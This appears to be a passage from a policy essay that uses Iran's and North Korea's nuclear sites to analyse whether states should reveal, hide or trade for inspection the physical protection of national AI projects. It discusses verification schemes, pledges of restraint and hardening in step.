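The details do not support the idea that North Korea escaped attack because it showed its plant openly, or that Iran was attacked because others caught it hiding one. North Korea's display revealed that it had lied about enrichment for years, which should have made its rivals more suspicious. After Iran was exposed, Fordow went nearly sixteen years without an air strike, and inspectors visited regularly during several of those years.

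| Site | How rivals learned of it | Did they know where to aim? | Did they know what was inside? | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, 2009 | Western intelligence, then an Iranian letter | Yes | Yes, once inspectors had access | In 2025 |
| Yongbyon hall, 2010 | North Korea showed it to American scholars | Yes | Partly, from one short tour | No |
| North Korean halls, 2024 and 2025 | Photographs in state media | Not from the photographs | Partly, from the photographs | No |
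| Isfahan plant, 2025 | Iran declared it to the IAEA | Not exactly | No | The suspected location, during the campaign that began the next day |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Satellite images and Iran's stated plans | Yes | No | Not by late November 2026 |

The attacked sites differed from the others more in their owners' ability to retaliate than in how rivals learned of them. North Korea could destroy much of Seoul and later threatened American cities. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and by 2025 it had lost much of its ability to hurt Israel through allies. Barak's comparison with North Korea obscured this difference. North Korea was already dangerous to attack before it had a centrifuge plant to protect, so its safety did not come from digging deep enough.

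North Korea's outcome fits the first of the three readings, that attack is futile, but Washington seems to have feared the consequences of an attack more than it doubted that bombing would work. Iran provides clear evidence that serious officials can hold the second reading, that time is running out, and plan attacks because of it, but also that they may not carry those plans out. The third reading, that protection calls for a heavier attack, gets some support from the bombs that the United States dropped on Fordow and from its interest in reaching deeper sites.

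Two cases cannot show how often rivals adopt each reading. Both are famous because rivals objected to the plants and considered attacking them. When a state buried a facility and its neighbors did not object, there was no crisis for historians to study, so these two cases probably make protection look more dangerous than it usually is.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Enrichment produces material for a known kind of weapon, and observers can measure how close a country is to building one. When Panetta claimed there was time for diplomacy, he could point to how much uranium Iran had and how far it had enriched it. Nobody has an equivalent measure for superintelligence, and people disagree about when it would become dangerous, so an official who argued for waiting would find it harder to prove there was time.

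A small enrichment plant inside a mountain has few commercial uses, which is why Obama could infer so much from Fordow's size. Most AI capacity is commercial, so a buried data center should raise less suspicion than Fordow did. Iran also had a legal duty to declare its enrichment plants, and the IAEA could report when Iran failed to do so. States have no such duty for data centers. Unlike the ABM Treaty, the IAEA's rules did not limit how a country could defend its sites.

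Model weights are a rough counterpart to Iran's missing uranium. Both are the most valuable product of their programs, and both can survive bombing that destroys the chips or centrifuges. But Iran needs working centrifuges to enrich its 60 percent uranium to weapons grade, whereas someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on any suitable chips that survive. Weights can also be copied easily, and they are much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium.

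Time may be the largest difference between the nuclear and AI cases. The United States had about fifteen years to study Fordow and develop a weapon for it. If an intelligence recursion took months to a few years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a rival facing a protected project might have to rely on the weapons it already had.

The United States and China both have large nuclear arsenals, so North Korea is probably the closer guide to whether either would openly attack the other. That case suggests that neither would bomb the other's data centers in peacetime, hardened or not. Iran is the better guide to sabotage short of open attack, since Stuxnet and the explosions at Natanz happened during years when nobody bombed its nuclear sites.

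## Should a state reveal its protection, hide it, or trade it for inspection?

A rival deciding whether to attack a protected AI project weighs how likely the attack is to succeed and how likely the project is to be dangerous. Revealing strong protection makes an attack look less likely to succeed, but may make the project look more dangerous. Hiding the protection changes neither estimate unless the rival finds out. The owner can also let outsiders inspect the work inside, or make promises about that work, to show that the project is less dangerous than it looks.

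### What to show and what to keep secret

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, distinguish ordinary weapons from clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an enemy learns of them. A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but if the United States can hack North Korean missiles through some flaw and disable them, North Korea can fix that flaw once it learns what it is. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. Then a spy ring told the Soviets about the tracking, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of that ability.

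Some of an AI program's protection works even when rivals know about it, such as a hundred meters of rock above a facility. Other protection depends on secrecy, such as storing a spare copy of the model weights in an unmarked warehouse.

Green and Long suggest asking how hard a capability would be to replace and how easily the adversary could counter it. In 1983 the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures. But the United States allegedly kept CANOPY WING, a program to interfere with Soviet command systems, secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

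By this test, an owner can reveal a deep bunker, since a rival may need years to develop a weapon for it, as the United States did for Fordow. It should hide the addresses of its backups and the layout of its networks, which a rival could exploit within days. It makes sense to announce that the bunker is deep but keep its geological survey secret, because the survey would help weapon designers. Green and Long add in a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated. That favors some openness about dispersal, at least for an owner that can open a new site when a rival finds an old one.

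A claim of protection without evidence may achieve nothing. Green and Long expect an adversary to disbelieve it, as happened when North Korea first said it could enrich uranium. One solution is to show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective, and apparently fed it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

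An AI developer might do something similar by switching off its largest data center in front of foreign observers and resuming the work at an undisclosed site. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives another reason for such drills: a system kept so secret that nobody practices with it may fail when needed. But a rival would still wonder whether the program could recover from losing five sites at once, at a moment the attacker chose.

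### Whether to wait until the work is finished

The earlier two-date example can show how the timing of disclosure matters. As before, the rival loses 100 if a dangerous project succeeds and 20 by attacking, and the new bunker will cut an attack's chance of success from 80 to 30 percent. Suppose the rival thinks the project is 40 percent likely to be dangerous if the owner announces the bunker, but 60 percent likely if the rival discovers a hidden one.

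| How the rival learns of the bunker | Chance of success now | Chance the project is dangerous | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner announces it as work starts | 80% | 40% | 12 | 4 | Attack now |
| Owner announces it halfway through | 55% | 40% | 2 | 4 | Wait |
| Rival discovers it halfway through | 55% | 60% | 13 | 6 | Attack now |
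| Owner announces it when finished | 30% | 40% | −8 | 4 | Wait |
| Rival discovers it when finished | 30% | 60% | −2 | 6 | Wait |

An owner that could keep the secret would do best to finish building before revealing the site. But a large excavation takes years, and satellites can photograph it, so the owner of a very large bunker should probably expect discovery partway through, as happened to Iran at Fordow. In the example, the rival then attacks a half-built site that it would have left alone if the owner had announced it. The rival switches to attacking when its estimate of the probability that the project is dangerous passes about 44 percent.

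Hidden protection also deters no one, because a rival may attack expecting an 80 percent chance of success when the true chance is 15 percent.

Secrecy can also keep a state's own officials from knowing about its protection. Green and Long describe classified war games in which participants hear only that some secret capability exists and will work. One organizer called this "magic pixie dust." A president who does not know that the AI program can survive an attack may retaliate harder than necessary.

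The owner can reduce the danger by starting with measures that outsiders can't easily see, such as better computer security and spare copies of the weights, and leaving the digging until last. If those measures alone had cut the rival's chance of success from 80 to 55 percent, the owner could announce them together with the start of construction. The rival would then be in the second row of the table, where it waits, instead of the first, where it attacks. But it would have to believe that the hidden measures worked, and losing its quieter options might push it toward missiles.

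### How much inspection is too much?

Letting inspectors in can reassure a rival about a project's purpose, but it can also help the rival attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) identifies this trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that their government prefers to use what they learn to attack or to build up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could watch more closely.

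After the 1991 Gulf War, the places that inspectors most needed to see in Iraq included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both protected him and had hidden his weapons programs. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect the regime, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programs by 1996. The owner of an AI site might likewise refuse inspection because it fears an attack, and so make the attack more likely.

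Hardening might ease the trade-off, because an owner loses less by letting inspectors see a site that can survive an attack. Coe and Vaynman do not make this argument, but it fits their model. Suppose an owner would gain 60 by secretly training a forbidden model and lose 40 if inspectors caught it in time, so it will comply if they have at least a 60 percent chance of catching it. Suppose also that the rival has a 20 percent chance of destroying the site without inspections, and that inspections add to this chance in proportion to how likely they are to catch cheating, bringing it to 60 percent when they are certain to do so. If the rival would attack whenever its chance exceeded 40 percent, the owner can safely accept only inspections with up to a 50 percent chance of catching it, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

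If hardening halves the rival's chance of destroying the site, that chance is only 30 percent even with the most thorough inspections. The owner can then let inspectors see everything, because barriers such as blast doors still obstruct an attacker who knows about them.

The same doors make cheating safer. If the rival can no longer threaten to bomb the site, an owner caught cheating might lose 20 instead of 40, and inspectors would need a 75 percent chance of catching it to deter cheating. The owner of the hardened site could tolerate inspections that strict. But if the owner lost nothing by being caught, even near-certain detection would not deter it. Trading inspection for protection therefore requires penalties that don't depend on sabotage, such as cutting off chip supplies.

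The argument works better for some owners than for others. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that it is harder to combine monitoring with security when forces are relatively small. A country with two large data centers risks more by showing them than a country with forty. Physical hardening does not stop hackers, and inspectors who learn how a site's network is arranged may help them. An owner that has exaggerated its protection also has reason to refuse inspection. Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections partly because they would have revealed how little it had in store, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard."

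### Is AI in a dead zone for arms control?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 weapons technologies to see why states could agree to limit some and not others. They asked how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are isolated from most other activities, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This isolation helped West Germany accept inspection. In 1967 its officials worried about industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspectors could show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, reducing the Soviet incentive to attack.

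The owner of a protected AI site would like the same bargain, but Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one is possible. They place AI in a "dead zone" with other technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and are spread through many other systems. Inspectors might have to examine the code, which could expose weapons and commercial products that the agreement didn't cover. Nearly all attempts to limit other technologies in this zone have failed, including American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons.

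In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments can sometimes make the military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos at remote sites, while the space rockets still stood above ground. The superpowers built the silos to help the missiles survive an attack, but the silos also made the missiles easier to distinguish from civilian rockets.

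States could try something similar with AI by reserving bunkers for military and backup systems and keeping commercial training above ground. They could also limit the bunkers' power and cooling. By the earlier rough calculation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about a hundred days at a 25-megawatt site, so it would take about 500 days in a five-megawatt bunker. Better chips would shorten that time, so the limit would need regular revision. Rivals could partly check the limit by satellite, without sending anyone inside, much as the naval powers of the 1920s relied on spies and newspapers to count one another's battleships.

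### Checking use without exposing secrets

Other proposals try to let inspectors learn only whether a state is complying. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a partial precedent. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they could not accept such inspections themselves. Coe and Vaynman describe a narrower solution, a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

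Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a version for AI. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size, and chips would use cryptography to report how much computing they had done without disclosing the training method. This suits a hardened site because the reports need not show where its entrances are or the thickness of its walls.

Daley wants such a system to be "filterable", meaning it separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what has left the site. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers this approach unproven against a hostile government. Months of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or when its chips tend to fail. As AI gets better at analyzing such data, states may want to report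 less. Their rivals would then have more doubts and demand more access.

Politicians also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Even perfect reports would cover only the chips that a state had declared, and only the training runs above the agreed size. Judging by Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models the company released that year. Daley points out that an alarm comes too late to serve as a warning if the model has already been trained and copied. A rival would have fewer ways to respond even to an early alarm if it could not strike the site.

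### Would promises survive dominance?

Inspectors can see what a site is doing today, but the rival also fears what the site's owner will do after pulling far ahead. Daley's agreement assumes that neither side expects a lasting advantage, because a country confident of gaining one would have little reason to warn its rival. The promises and rewards that other writers suggest have the same problem.

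Karl Mueller, writing in the Kreps collection, proposes making peace more attractive to the potential attacker. The United States could share some technology with China, develop AI jointly with it, or be more open about its own plans. It could also leave its data centers exposed on purpose, but Mueller warns that a state cannot get the most out of both protection and vulnerability. A state that hardens its data centers has largely given up vulnerability as a form of reassurance and must rely on the other measures.

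Rewards work best if they continue for as long as both sides behave well. Access to American chips might give China a continuing reason not to sabotage American laboratories. But an American government that no longer needed Chinese restraint would lose little by cutting off the chips. Mueller suggests allies might help if they took part in a joint AI project and China expected them to moderate American behavior. That would reassure China only while the United States needed its allies.

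Mazarr proposes that each country formally pledge not to attack the other's AI program. He admits that there is too little trust for such pledges to solve the problem, but sees them as a base for further steps. A pledge could calm an owner that would otherwise rush its work for fear of sabotage. But it limits what the potential attacker may do, while the attacker fears what the owner will do later. Mazarr also suggests that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities, which addresses that fear more directly. However, a government that shows restraint while others can still punish it may stop once they cannot.

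In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address this objection by asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but that may not be enough. If a dominant country would gain 100 by crushing a rival and lose 10 in reputation, the promise will not stop a government that wants to crush that rival. An aggressive government could also make the promise, wait until it was dominant, and then break it.

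Governments change as well. If each new administration had a 90 percent chance of keeping the promise, the chance of four in a row keeping it would be about 66 percent. But Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, introduced in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from leadership transitions can make arms control possible.

Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to make aggression difficult or impossible, whatever a future government wants. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI models and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. They accept that even with these measures, it would be hard to reassure an adversary who was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power.

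Most adversaries will be less certain, which makes modest reassurance more useful. Suppose China thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI can give one country decisive power, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 70 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. Multiplying these gives a 39 percent chance of disaster. If American commitments lowered the last figure to 45 percent, the chance of disaster would fall to about 25 percent. In the two-date example, the rival attacks a bunker at the start of construction only if it thinks that chance is above about 29 percent. So a promise that China only half believed might still prevent an attack. It would not reduce the fear that Americans would lose control of their AI.

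### Hardening in step

Two rivals could also agree to protect their programs at the same time, in stages, with inspections between stages. In the two-date example, building the whole bunker at once would cut the rival's chance of a successful attack by 50 points, enough to prompt an immediate attack. Suppose the owner instead built half, lowering that chance from 80 to 55 percent, and then stopped while inspectors checked what the site was for. Waiting would then be worth 14 to the rival and attacking at once 12, so the rival would wait. The owner could finish the bunker if the inspectors found nothing dangerous.

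The pause helps only if the rival learns something from it. If the inspectors could not tell what the computers were doing, the rival would again have reason to attack before the first stage. Each country would also have to judge whether both were gaining protection at the same rate, and equal amounts of concrete might not provide equal protection. A few buried sites could protect most of a small program but only a fraction of a large one.

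If the two countries harden in step, the weaker one gets an AI program that the stronger one would find hard to sabotage, which a promise alone could not give it. It could use that program to catch up, or to develop defenses against whatever the leader invented. But if the leader reached superintelligence first and used it to break into the other's bunkers, that protection might last no longer than a promise. Hardening in step is therefore most reassuring when the two programs are close in capability, and a country that is far behind may still prefer to keep its rival vulnerable to sabotage.
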